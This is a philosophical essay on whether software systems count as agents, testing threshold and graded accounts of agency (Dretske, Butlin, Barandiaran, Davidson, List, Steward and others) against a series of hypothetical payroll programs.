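An agent must also form goals beyond those it started with. A capuchin monkey that has learned to crack food open with a stone may begin trying to crack other objects. Knowing an agent's type is enough to anticipate the range of its behaviour but not to predict it fully, because each agent has its own history.

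Two copies of Program 4 at different companies would always treat the same series of failures identically, whereas copies of Program 5 would come to differ as they dealt with different banks. Program 5 therefore has at least the beginnings of an individual history, but it falls short of this threshold because it can learn to vary only a delay and never forms a goal.

In 2024, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil judged that language models were not yet agents. One of their examples was Coscientist, which used GPT-4 to plan and run chemistry experiments. It could not add to its four tools, and it returned to its starting state after each experiment.

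The "generative agents" of Park and colleagues, characters in a simulated town, came closer. Each kept a growing record of its experiences and used it to plan its days. When one character organised a Valentine's party, those who accepted her invitation changed their plans for the day. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil accepted that these characters fitted the model inside the simulation, but thought the town too limited to show more than that. They proposed combining such a memory with tools like Coscientist's. They saw no barrier in principle to systems that met their conditions, and said these might exist by the time their paper appeared.

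Program 6 has the combination van Lier and Muñoz-Gil described, a lasting memory and tools that affect the real world. To pass their threshold, it would also need to extend its repertoire, perhaps by writing a script that checks account numbers and keeping it for the next month, and to form new goals, such as getting bank details from every new employee before her first payday. Forming new goals may not be hard, since they count new plans as new goals and accepted a change of plans for a party as enough. They don't say how much history or how large a repertoire is required, so a system could approach their threshold gradually, and no one could say when it had crossed it.

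### Dretske's conditions and an image classifier

The philosopher Fred Dretske gave a more exact account of what a system's past must contribute. As Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains it, Dretske held that an action is behaviour governed by thought, and that learning is what gives thought this role. An output of a system is an action if it results from learning that meets three conditions:

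- Internal states of a certain type correlate with some feature of the environment.
- The system learns to produce the output when it is in those states.
- It learns this partly because the states correlate with that feature.

Suppose a bird learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. The bird learns to peck when this state occurs because the state indicates red pellets, which taste good. What the state indicates therefore helps explain why the bird pecks, so Dretske considers the state something like a belief that red pellets are there.

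Program 4 fails the second condition. Its count of three failures may well correlate with wrong account details, but the programmers made that count trigger an email. Program 5 seems to meet all three conditions. It has a state for each bank, it learns to wait five days when it is in the state for a particular bank, and it learns this because payments to that bank take five days to clear.

Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, sorts pictures into a thousand categories. For each training picture, it assigned a probability to every category, and the training procedure compared these probabilities with the correct label and adjusted the strengths of the network's connections. Over many pictures, some pattern of activity came to correlate with pandas, and because of this correlation the network learned to output "panda" when the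 pattern occurred.

AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's criterion, yet it doesn't seem to pursue anything. It has a function, but so does a heart, and hearts aren't agents. Someone who accepts a very low threshold could accept AlexNet as an agent. But Butlin's case is stronger than an appeal to intuition, because he identifies something that AlexNet's training lacked.

### Learning what leads to what

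AlexNet's training is an example of supervised learning, in which the feedback gives the correct output for the input just received, and the system's answers don't affect which input comes next. In reinforcement learning, the feedback is only a number, the reward, and the system's outputs affect its later inputs. A system from 2015 learned to play Atari games this way, with the score as its reward. In such games, a move that adds nothing to the score may be the only way to reach a position where high scores are possible.

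The Atari system used a method called Q-learning, which keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow from taking action a in situation s. After each action it calculates an error:

R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward just received, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. The system then corrects a fraction of the error in its old estimate, Q(s, a).

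Suppose a system can take action a, which gives an immediate reward of 1 and ends the round, or action b, which gives no reward but leads to a second situation. The only action there, c, gives a reward of 10 and ends the round. The discount factor is 0.9, every estimate starts at 0, and the system corrects half of each error. It tries both routes once on each pass.

| After pass | Estimate for a | Estimate for b | Estimate for c |
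|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 4.5 | 8.75 |

On the first pass, b earns no reward and leads to a situation whose estimated value is still 0, so the estimate for b stays at 0. The system then receives a reward of 10 for c and raises its estimate for c to 5. On the second pass, the error for b is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and the system raises the estimate for b by half of that, to 2.25. The estimate for a can never rise above 1, so b now has the higher value even though it has never earned a reward directly. With a discount of 0, the estimate for b would stay at 0.

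Butlin proposes that agency requires learning instrumental behaviour, in which a system produces an output because of what it makes possible later. On this account, an agent must produce some of its outputs selectively through a process that includes learning, is sensitive to how outputs affect later inputs, and works to increase some form of feedback over a whole series of interactions. AlexNet does not qualify because its learning takes no account of what its answers lead to. A robot programmed with the route through a maze does not qualify either, because it learned nothing, even though each of its turns serves a later end.

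Some systems also learn a model of which actions lead to which situations, and search ahead through it before acting. Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that such systems have a form of agency that may reasonably be called acting for reasons.

In the example above, search lets a system adapt sooner when rewards change. Suppose the estimates have settled at 1 for a, 9 for b and 10 for c, and then c stops giving a reward. After encountering this once, a system with a model can look ahead on the next round, find that b now leads to nothing, and choose a. A system with only the stored estimates will choose b five more times, because the change in c's value reaches b's estimate gradually.

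*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) holds that agency itself requires a similar ability, the ability to model what different actions would lead to. This threshold seems higher than Butlin's, since a system with only stored estimates has no such model.

### Two versions of Program 5

Butlin's account would probably exclude Program 5 in the payroll series, even though the program adapts and learns. The account generally excludes systems that solve "multi-armed bandit" problems, in which a system learns which of several options gives the best results but its choices don't change the situation it faces next. Program 5 is much like these systems. Its options are delays, and it doesn't learn what its retries lead to.

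With a small change to the example, Program 5 would choose the option with the longer average wait. Suppose one bank accepts 60% of retries made after one day and 50% of those made after three days. If a one-day retry fails, the bank freezes the account, and the payment goes through only twenty days later. If a three-day retry fails, a second retry three days later always succeeds. Program 5 chooses one day because 60% is higher than 50%. But the average wait is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 21 = 9 days, compared with 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 6 = 4.5 days if it first retries after three days.

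The programmers could have Program 5 record the total wait until each employee is paid, including any later retries, and choose the first delay that gives the lowest average total wait. It would then learn to wait three days because of what happens after a failure. Butlin accepts a method of this type, Monte Carlo control, as sufficient for agency, even though it only averages the total reward that followed each choice and does not represent which situation a choice leads to.

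The revised program is a good candidate for a minimal agent, just past the threshold. The change also gets employees their money sooner. But the two versions differ by only one column in a file, and it's hard to believe that this could turn a program into an agent. A defender could reply that small changes often have large effects, and that the column lets the program learn something it couldn't have learned before.

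### Why learning and not design?

Suppose Program 4's programmers notice from complaints that one bank needs five days, and write this into the code. Program 5 learns the same thing from its own records. The two programs treat that bank identically, but only Program 5's retry can be an action on Dretske's account. As Butlin reports, Dennett (1991), in *Ways of Establishing Harmony*, objected that it isn't clear why learning must establish the connection, when evolution or design could do so.

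Dennett (1988) had already argued, in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, that there is no deep difference between how people's states and artefacts' states get their meaning. He imagines a vending machine that accepts American quarters and ends up in Panama, where it accepts quarter-balboas, which are the same size and weight. He argues that whether its "accept" state now means that a quarter-balboa is present depends on whether somebody selected the machine for that job, even if nothing inside it has changed. Dretske would say that the machine's states have only the meaning we give them and that people are different, but Dennett applies the same rules to people. If he is right, learning has no special power to give a state its meaning.

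*Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993) makes another objection to Dretske's requirement. A system can acquire a new state that represents something, or an existing state can begin to represent something. Designers could therefore give a machine states "destined" to represent particular things once it is in use. Program 4's count of three failures might come to represent wrong account details in this way, although the program never learned to send the email.

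Butlin considers two replies on Dretske's behalf. The first is that without the learning requirement, thermostats and some plants would be agents. The scarlet gilia, for example, changes the colour of its flowers at the height of summer, so it presumably has an internal state that tracks the season. Butlin finds this reply unsatisfying, and it wouldn't persuade Franklin and Graesser, who accept the thermostat as an agent. The second is that an agent should have some independence from what its designers knew. The programmers supplied the five days in Program 4, whereas Program 5 found them for itself. Butlin thinks a full justification would need more than this, but grants Dretske the requirement to discuss the rest of the theory.

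Räz (2016) argues in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency* that agency requires control, and that a system has control only if the mechanism behind its behaviour is its own. The mechanism can become the system's own only through learning. Räz compares three defenders in a simple game. An attacker shows an arrow and then moves left or right, and the defender must move the same way to block it. The designers wire the first defender to follow the arrow, so it succeeds from the start. The second always moves at random and succeeds half the time. The third begins at random, but each success makes it more likely to repeat the successful move. Räz regards only the third as a candidate for agency, and only after some practice, because at first the designers and chance account for everything it does.

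The designers also chose the third defender's learning rule, as Räz admits. They could let the system modify that rule too, but then some further rule would have to govern the modifications. People didn't choose how their brains learn either, so nobody would have control if it had to be entirely their own. If control need only be partly a system's own, it comes in degrees, and Räz does write of a rudimentary degree of control and of agency.

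In a variation on the game, the attacker begins pointing the wrong way after 250 rounds. The first defender then fails every time, while the third gradually recovers. This suggests a better reason to care about learning, which is that it lets a system cope with changes its designers didn't foresee. That matters whether or not the system "owns" its mechanism, but it is only a reason to care whether a system can still learn, not how a system that has stopped learning came to be as it is.

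### Systems that have stopped learning

Engineers often train a system with reinforcement learning until it performs well and then freeze it, so that it stops learning. If agents are systems that can learn, freezing ends their agency. Butlin instead defines agents as systems that perform actions, and counts an output as an action if the right kind of learning helped to cause it. A frozen system can therefore still be an agent. On this definition, a system becomes an agent gradually during training, as learning comes to explain more of what it does. So although the definition sets a threshold, there is no definite moment when a system crosses it.

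The importance of history is clearest when two systems behave identically. Engineers could use supervised learning to train a second network to copy everything the frozen system does. Butlin denies that the copy is an agent, because its own learning was never sensitive to the effects of its outputs. Yet if the copy is perfect and both systems stay frozen, no test of their behaviour could distinguish them, and a company would need the same safeguards for each.

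Butlin can answer that history determines what counts as success. If both systems make the same bad move in a game, the original has failed to get the reward its training promoted, while the copy has correctly reproduced its example. This difference matters for explaining and evaluating the two systems, but it doesn't help predict what they will do next.

Suppose the language model in Program 6 learned by reinforcement on tasks with many steps and its makers then froze it, so that only the program's memory file still changes. For Dretske and Butlin, the earlier training is enough for agency, and Program 6 would still be an agent if somebody deleted its notes every night. For van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, the notes matter because they are the individual's accessible history. Under the classes of Kagan and colleagues, the answer again depends on what belongs to the rule, since a note to "wait five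 days with this bank" has the same function as the number in Program 5's file.

The verdict is less clear if the model learned only to predict text. Butlin argued in 2022 that such models are not agents, because during training their outputs had no effect on their later inputs. But Program 6 also includes the loop that calls the model, the tools and the notes. Suppose a retry leads to a frozen account, and the model writes a note not to retry at that bank within three days. Next month it reads the note and waits. Program 6 now behaves differently because of the result of an earlier action, and the change helps it get people paid. That looks like the learning Butlin requires, even though the model hasn't changed. If it is, Program 6 can be an agent even though its language model is not.

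## Views that require self-maintenance or acting for reasons

Program 6 may learn not to retry too soon at a particular bank, but if the staff go unpaid, only they and the company suffer. The program runs again an hour later as before. Some philosophers and scientists think such a system isn't acting, however well it learns, because its goals are not its own in the way a living thing's are. Most philosophers of action instead take acting to mean doing things for reasons, so an agent needs beliefs and desires, or intentions, that lead it to do what it does.

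### Systems that keep themselves going

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) describe an agent as a system that does something by itself in an environment, according to some goal or norm. They expect everyone to accept this description, and they derive three conditions from it: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity. They hold that each condition is necessary for agency and that the three together are sufficient.

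Individuality means that the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A cell does this by making its own membrane. An observer can group a table, a lamp and a computer together as a "workplace", but nothing about these objects separates them from the rest of the office. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that if an agent needed an observer to say where it ends, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end. But stopping this regress only requires that some individuals define themselves without help. Those could be the observers, so it doesn't follow that everything that acts must define itself.

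Interactional asymmetry means that the system is the active source of its interaction with its environment. Barandiaran and colleagues reject two ways of measuring this. The first is by which side supplies the energy, but a gliding bird directs its flight even though the wind carries it. The second is by which side's changes statistically predict the other's, but diving off a cliff differs from falling off it only for a split second, after which gravity and the air dominate both descents.

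They settle on a weaker requirement, that the system changes the terms of the interaction:

dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S), where p is part of Q, during an interval T

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions that constrain how they affect each other. In the first two equations, S and E each change at a rate that depends on both. The third equation is asymmetric because the agent's state changes some of the conditions, p, for a limited time, T, while the environment typically does nothing comparable. For example, when a diver stands on a cliff, the ground holds her up. Her muscle movements change S, which takes her off the ground, and she begins to fall freely. The same movements in the middle of a field would only make her hop, so this effect also depends on the rest of Q.

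Program 3 seems to do something similar when it writes its next payday into the scheduler, because the entry determines when it and the bank will next affect each other. But one could treat the entry as one more variable in S, and then the third equation has nothing left to describe. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that this is often the modeller's choice. Kagan and colleagues have the same difficulty separating a system's rule from its state.

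Normativity means that the interaction can succeed or fail by the system's own standard. A bacterium can fail to find sugar, and falls apart if it goes too long without any, whereas a planet cannot fail to obey the laws of nature. Barandiaran and colleagues apply all three conditions to five cases.

| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
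| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten whose mother warms it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The verdicts in the last column concern particular interactions, because Barandiaran and colleagues define a system as an agent only "for a particular coupling" with its environment. A person with a tremor is still plainly an agent when she reaches for a glass. Agency in this sense is closer to the use of the capacity Ferrero describes than to the capacity itself, which a person keeps while briefly unconscious.

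They also give a yes or no verdict in every case, although they write that normativity can be "stronger or weaker" and that a system may perform a function gradually better. They describe kinds of agency richer than the minimum, such as that of honey bees, which may find their way home by restoring a remembered sequence of views. Their view is therefore mixed, but they don't say how strong a norm must be before it counts.

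All six payroll programs fail the self-maintenance requirement, because the company pays for the server, the programmers supply the goal, and nothing a program does keeps it in existence. Barandiaran and colleagues explicitly reject systems as models of agency if they only satisfy norms imposed from outside, such as a fixed function to optimise. This appears to exclude the Atari system because its designers chose the reward, although Butlin's account would accept it.

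### From a chatbot to a persistent agent

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the three conditions to ChatGPT in *Transforming Agency*, and their 2025 revision also discusses agents built from language models. They conclude that language models fail the individuality and normativity conditions and partly fail the asymmetry condition.

Several of Barandiaran and Almendros's points concern a chatbot of 2024, which does nothing until a prompt arrives, keeps no memory except the text that goes back into its input, and doesn't detect a mistake unless someone asks about it. They compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and leaves himself notes and photographs. Program 6 has such notes in its memory file, its heartbeat replaces the user's prompt, and the bank's reports reveal some of its mistakes. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that additions like these increase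 the asymmetry, because the model can partly rewrite the text that drives it.

They also thought it too early to say whether such systems could even operate as if they were agents, because small errors build up when no human catches them. That doubt is now outdated, since language-model agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Their other points still apply to Program 6. People keep it running, the company sets its goal, and it is in no danger if it fails. It is also hard to say what the individual would be. For ChatGPT, the candidates are the text, the network and the hardware. Program 6 adds a loop and a memory file to that list, and its language model may run on another company's machines and serve thousands of other customers.

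Barandiaran and Almendros call a language model's purposeful-looking output "purpose-structured" because people wrote the training text with purposes in mind, and the model reproduces the structure without having the purposes. But the structure's outside origin can't be the whole reason to deny that the model has purposes, since a bacterium's tendency to swim towards sugar also came from outside, through evolution. That tendency counts as the bacterium's own because a bacterium that finds no sugar dies. The argument therefore rests mainly on whether a system's survival depends on what it does.

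### A program that pays for its own server

Programmers could make a program's continued existence depend on what it does. Suppose they give a copy of Program 6 a bank account and let it run the payroll of several small firms for a fee. It uses the fees to pay a hosting company for its server, and if it misses a bill, the company wipes the disk.

In Barandiaran and colleagues' full definition, an individual is a network of processes. Each process depends on at least one other in the network, helps at least one other to continue, and would tend to run down without the rest. Running the program, earning fees and renting the server seem to form such a network. The program needs the server to run, the fees are the only source of rent, and fees arrive only if the program runs. The customers and the hosting company belong to the environment, because they would carry on without the program. The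 rest of the definition requires the individual to change its dealings with the environment in a way that keeps it going, and the program can do this when its balance falls by looking for new customers or a cheaper host.

This network depends on a contract, and the hosting company could waive an unpaid bill, whereas no one can waive a cell's need for sugar. That difference doesn't by itself disqualify the network, because Barandiaran and colleagues allow norms that begin outside an individual, such as social norms, provided that the individual adopts them and succeeds or fails by them. The program also doesn't have to repair its own code. Their definition concerns processes, and Barandiaran and Almendros require only that a system "self-produces or at least self-sustains".

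The bigger problem is that a much simpler program could qualify as an agent. Suppose the programmers also give Program 4 a bank account from which it pays its rent, and add one rule that raises its fee by 5% whenever its balance drops below two months' rent. Program 4 would then adjust its dealings with its customers in a way that keeps it running. On this view, these changes would make it an agent, while the original Program 6, which can do far more, would still not be one.

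Barandiaran and colleagues add a requirement in a footnote that might exclude the self-funding Program 6. The regulation must come from the system as a whole and not from a part that follows a fixed norm whatever state the rest is in. The fee rule is such a part, and the program's language model may be another. But they admit that this requirement is hard to spell out, and they leave open what to say about reflexes, which also work independently of the rest of an animal. As the definition stands, the program meets the first condition.

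This counts against using self-maintenance to decide whether a program acts. The hosting bill gives the second program something to lose, but it hardly changes how the program deals with a bounced payment. If the first program wasn't acting when it emailed an employee, it's hard to see why the second one is. A company would probably prefer the first program, and Barandiaran and Almendros suggest that language models' lack of genuine agency may be a safety feature.

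### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Someone on hunger strike is acting, although she puts her survival at risk. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that she is maintaining an identity of another kind, since they think people's goals ultimately rest on preserving who they take themselves to be. A simpler explanation is that she is acting because she refuses food for a reason.

This idea underlies what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the standard theory, which holds that something is an intentional action if the right mental states cause it in the right way. For Donald Davidson, those states were a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. For example, a woman turns on the light because she wants to see and believes that the switch will let her. If this also alerts a burglar, she has alerted him, but not intentionally. Michael Bratman argued that intentions can't be reduced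 to beliefs and desires, because people settle on plans ahead of time and then reason within them.

The words "in the right way" are necessary because of cases like Davidson's climber. He wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope and intends to loosen his grip, but the intention unnerves him so much that his hands slip. His mental state caused the movement he intended, yet he didn't let go on purpose. Similarly, suppose Program 6 plans to stop a duplicate payment, and the plan is so long that writing it to the memory file crashes the connection to the bank, which cancels the payment. The plan caused the intended result, but the program didn't carry out the plan.

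Programs 1 to 5 do badly on this theory. Program 5's stored delay reflects how long a bank takes, so it is a little like a belief. But Davidson and others require that a thinker can use its beliefs as premises, combining them with its goals to work out what to do, and Program 5 can only put the number into one fixed instruction. Kim Sterelny has pointed out that a drive, a basic mechanism that represents nothing, sometimes explains an animal's behaviour just as well as a desire does. A drive is also enough to explain Program 4's persistence with failed payments.

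Program 6 might write that a new employee has given no bank details, that payday is on Friday, and that it should ask her today. These sentences look like a belief, a deadline and a plan. If the plan goes into the memory file, the next run starts from it, which is much of what Bratman thought intentions do for people. But the sentences might only resemble what people with beliefs write, and the plan might not influence what the model does next.

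Even if Programs 4 and 5 have no beliefs, they could still act in a simpler sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that one can accept minimal agency and treat the standard theory as an account of intentional agency only. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, thinks the traditional focus on human intentional action has made it difficult for philosophers to give a positive account of anything more elementary. They can say how the spider crossing a table falls short of human action, but not what it succeeds in doing.

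### Evidence that a program has reasons

List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, offers a test for intentional agency, which he regards as one of three requirements for free will. He defines a belief as a representation of how things are, and a desire as a representation of how they should be or a ranking of possible outcomes. The test is whether there are good explanatory reasons to describe a system as having beliefs and desires. List takes the idea from Dennett but prefers to treat a successful explanation as evidence of a real capacity, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive.

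List argues that a language model could have beliefs even though it follows an algorithm. A person is likewise an assembly of cells, none of which believes anything, yet we can't explain voting or promise-keeping without mentioning beliefs. One objection is that a language model may have no stable beliefs, because it may contradict itself when a user rewords a question. List replies that a system trained only to predict text could develop beliefs as a by-product, because an accurate picture of the world helps with prediction. He cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found units inside language models that encode places and dates and work reliably across differently worded prompts. This is better evidence for beliefs than for desires, because a system can represent places and dates without wanting anything.

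List's requirement of causal control is easier to test. A mental state controls an action if the action would not happen without the state, and would still happen with the state in similar circumstances. Suppose Program 6 has a note to wait three days before retrying at one bank. The programmers can delete the note and see whether the program retries sooner. They can then restore it, change the wording of the bank's report, and see whether the program still waits. If the program retries sooner without the note and still waits with it, the note made the difference, which helps settle the doubt about whether plans affect what the program does.

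Program 4's count of three failures would pass the same two checks, but the mental description isn't needed, because the code that sends the email is short and explains everything. The company would learn almost nothing about why Program 6 wrote to the new employee from a full account of the calculations inside the model, whereas the missing bank details and the approaching payday explain it well. List's test therefore separates Program 6 from the others, but it does so by comparing two explanations, and one can be slightly or much better than the other.

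In *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), Wong argues that explanations of behaviour are not enough. He compares a researcher who relies on them to a field biologist who can only watch an unknown species, and one who relies on architecture to a physiologist who starts from clear examples of agents and asks which internal mechanisms let them act. The field biologist tends to see agents everywhere, as people do when they watch simple shapes move around a screen, while the physiologist tends towards chauvinism and may dismiss a system only because it isn't built like an animal. Wong thinks we need both kinds of evidence, since we would withdraw a judgement based on behaviour if we found nothing inside the system to support it.

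The payroll programs differ in what evidence is available about them. The programmers can read every line of code in Programs 1 to 5, and they learn nothing more by watching the payments. With Program 6, they can observe plenty of behaviour but only partly understand the model that produces it.

Wong's example was ChatGPT, which came close to passing for human in conversation. He thought researchers still had good reason for doubt, partly because it did poorly on ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles. He took this to suggest that it lacked the specific abilities that support general competence in people. That evidence is out of date, because Barandiaran and Almendros report that models improved so quickly that a harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, was needed by March 2025. Wong's other reason, that nobody understands how the architecture produces the behaviour, doesn't depend on test scores.

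Interpreting architectural evidence also requires a theory. Wong suggests that reinforcement learning would appear to give ChatGPT goals of its own "in some sense". Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that the goals belong to the people who designed that training. They agree about how engineers built the system but disagree about what makes a goal one's own.

### The power to refrain

Steward (2012), in *The Metaphysical Presuppositions of Moral Responsibility*, thinks the standard theory of action leaves out the agent. On that theory, an action is a movement caused "in the right way" by a belief and a desire. She argues that no one has explained what "in the right way" means without circularity, except by saying that it is the way that makes the agent the source of the movement. The theory also has difficulty accounting for pacing up and down or jiggling a foot, since it's hard to find a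 belief and a desire behind every such movement.

Steward instead holds that an agent has a two-way power, to do something or not to do it. However strong someone's reasons and however firm her decision, nothing settles what her body will do until she acts. Animals have this power too. A bored cat that spots a mouse may be unable to resist stalking it, but it can still take one route or another, or pause on the way. Steward infers that agency is incompatible with determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, because a cat whose every step was already fixed would have nothing left to settle.

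On this view, none of the payroll programs is an agent. Given the same code, stored data and input, Programs 1 to 5 always do the same thing. Program 6 may not, because a language model's output is often partly random. But then a random number settles what happens, and Steward holds that indeterminism is necessary for agency but not sufficient. She also takes an agent to be something that controls its body, and observes that we think of a cat, but not a computer, as having a body.

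List also requires that an agent could have done otherwise, but Program 6 would meet this requirement on his view. Its goal and its notes may leave several actions open even if the exact state of every circuit allows only one. He thinks the coarser description, in terms of the goal and notes, is the relevant one because we use it to explain choices.

Steward's main evidence is that people, even infants, treat some things as sources of their own motion. She argues that this way of thinking probably evolved because it picks out a real difference between animals and other things. It probably does, but the difference need not be a two-way power. It could be that one has to consider what is going on inside a cat to predict how it will move, while a stone's motion depends mostly on what is pushing it. That distinction would be useful even in a deterministic world, and it would put Program 6 nearer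 to the cat than to the stone.

### Whether beliefs and intentions come in degrees

The standard theory looks like a threshold view, since an event either has the right causes or doesn't, but the causes might themselves be matters of degree. In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), the computer scientist Chai and the philosopher of action Railton think a system can be more or less able to represent its surroundings, pursue goals, plan and learn. A motion-sensitive light switch has hardly any of these abilities. A sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds a place to settle on a reef, has more, as does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that the larva and the vacuum cleaner are agents, as long as one remembers how limited they are.

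The payroll programs suggest that a state can be partly a belief. This is different from partial confidence, since someone may be only 60% sure that it will rain, but her state is still fully a belief. Program 5 uses its record of a bank's delays for one purpose. A slightly better program might also use the record to tell employees when to expect their money. Program 6 can use it for both purposes, and to suggest that someone change banks. The more a system can do with a piece of information, and the more consistently it does so, the more the information works like a belief. Intentions also vary by degree, since a plan may guide the program for one hourly run or for a month.

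A defender of the standard theory could accept that agency comes in degrees for the same reason. She could also set a minimum, and the requirement that beliefs serve as premises suggests where. Program 6 combines pieces of information to produce courses of action that its programmers hadn't already written down, which Program 5 never does. Ten facts can form 45 pairs and a hundred can form 4,950, so a system like Program 6 can deal with far more situations than anyone could list. Because the number of combinations grows steadily, but having any at all differs from having none, the standard theory fits the mixed view better than a pure threshold, with the minimum somewhere between Programs 5 and 6.

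### Whether these views exclude machines by their origin

Critics could object that both families of view exclude software because of its origin. The only case in the table that passes is a living thing, and the standard theory is modeled on adult humans. On this objection, whether a system is an agent should depend on how it works, not on whether somebody made it.

Neither family of views makes a system's origin a condition of agency. On the self-maintenance view, a cell built by chemists would be an agent from the start if it maintained itself and sought out its own food. Barandiaran and colleagues state that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, and they think networks of habits or of brain activity might also qualify. Barandiaran and Almendros leave open whether genuine digital agency is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia, however, reads Barandiaran and colleagues as requiring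 metabolism, and concludes that on their view artificial systems lack even minimal agency. On the standard theory, agency depends only on whether a system has the right states and whether they cause what it does, so it doesn't matter who put them there.

The complaint is stronger when it concerns the choice of examples. Theorists who derive their conditions from animals and people may miss agents that work in ways nobody has considered, and Wong asks what reason there could be for excluding an architecture in advance. Barandiaran and colleagues' reason is that they see no way for a goal to belong to the system itself unless the system maintains itself.

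Yet a payroll clerk's goal of paying everyone on time also comes from the company, and she acts when she pursues it. Chai and Railton point out that people and other natural agents can form and change their final goals, whereas humans still mostly set the final goals of AI systems. The clerk could decide she no longer cares about the job, an option Program 6 doesn't have. But she can act without exercising that option, and on an ordinary payday she never thinks of it.

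## Agency as several capacities that each come in degrees

On a threshold view, the test of agency is a single ability, such as learning or acting for reasons. On a graded view, agency can involve several abilities, and a system has more agency the more it has of each. A cat, a chess program and a payroll system then differ in several ways, and nobody has to decide which difference makes something an agent.

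### Reasons for thinking in degrees

Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the traditional definitions of agency fail for AI systems. A narrow definition like Davidson's requires beliefs and desires that arise within the system itself, and Longin thinks no AI system has them. He argues that a broad definition like that of Barandiaran and colleagues counts every AI system as an agent, including programs that follow handwritten rules. Both definitions therefore classify a diagnostic program and a humanoid robot the same way, although the two seem very different.

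The second half of this argument is weak. Longin makes AI systems fit the broad definition by counting their energy use, their statistical effects on the environment and the goals programmers gave them, but Barandiaran and colleagues reject all three. His complaint does apply to Russell and Norvig's definition, under which every program can count as an agent.

Longin's solution is a scale with the broad definition at the bottom, the narrow one at the top and further levels in between. For a middle level he suggests a "minimal theory of mind", which psychologists use to explain how young children keep track of other people without fully understanding beliefs. A child with this ability can see that someone is reaching for a toy and expect them to look for it where they last saw it. This is an odd test of agency, because a spider can cross a table without working out what anyone else wants.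 The scale also consists of a few thresholds, and Longin himself calls it discrete.

A better argument for degrees is that a yes-or-no verdict can tell us too little about how systems differ. Dung (2025) points out in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that if agency has no degrees, and either nearly everything is an agent or only humans are, then the word can explain very few differences between systems. Franklin and Graesser's definition, for example, counts both Program 4 and Program 6 as agents, which doesn't help a company decide how closely to supervise each.

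But a defender of a threshold can describe those differences without calling them degrees of agency, just as biologists can describe how bats differ from whales without calling either more of a mammal. So the argument is a reason to record how well a system plans and learns, but it doesn't settle whether planning better makes a system more of an agent.

Chai and Railton also argue that agency could have evolved step by step from parts that weren't agents, since even a very limited capacity to pursue goals would have helped early organisms get what they needed to survive. This makes it plausible that agency comes in degrees, though a gradual process can still reach a threshold.

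### "Increasingly agentic" systems

Researchers who study the harms of AI had a more practical reason to talk about degrees. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, wanted to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do. They declined to define agency as something a system has or lacks, and named four characteristics that tend to increase it, especially in combination:

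- Underspecification: how far the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it.
- Directness of impact: how far it affects the world with no human in between.
- Goal-directedness: how far it acts as if its designers had built it to achieve some measurable objective.
- Long-term planning: how far its decisions depend on one another over time, or its predictions reach into the future.

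Chan and colleagues give the example of a literature review. A person using a search engine has to type the queries, read the papers and write up the results, while a more agentic system needs only the topic. Yet they also say that many factory robots are highly autonomous but have no agency, because they affect only the product they are making. This is a yes-or-no judgment, and the four characteristics don't account for it.

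The noun "agenticness", which Bent also uses, dates from the same year. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025) takes the term from Shavit and colleagues (2023) and uses it to describe agency as a spectrum. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) still uses the four characteristics, listing them as the properties that give agentic systems risks beyond those of the models inside them.

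### Degrees in the experience of acting

Rigato (2019), in *From My Arm Rising to Me Raising It*, argues from the experience of acting that agency comes in degrees. She compares patients' and healthy people's reports of their own movements, and sorts behaviour by how much the person takes part in producing it.

| Type | Example | Can the person stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Zombie-like behaviour | One hand unbuttons a shirt while the other tries to button it | No |
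| Alienated behaviour | A patient with brain damage puts on every pair of glasses she sees, one on top of another | No |
| Reactive behaviour | A tic that comes without warning | No |
| Purposive behaviour | Stealing by a kleptomaniac | With effort |
| Spontaneous action | Making breakfast during a conversation | Easily |
| Action on the spot | Picking a pair of socks | Easily |
| Deliberative action | Deciding whether to take a job far away | Easily |

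Rigato draws a line between purposive behaviour and spontaneous action, where "the agent enters the picture". There are degrees on both sides, but only the last three types are actions. Her view therefore combines a threshold with degrees, although she introduces it by suggesting that agency comes in degrees.

The table ranks pieces of behaviour, and one person could do most of them in a single week, so it doesn't show that some beings are more capable of acting than others. The line also falls where stopping goes from difficult to easy, which looks like a difference of degree. Rigato would answer that the person also starts to form an intention there, which she can drop when she finds a reason to.

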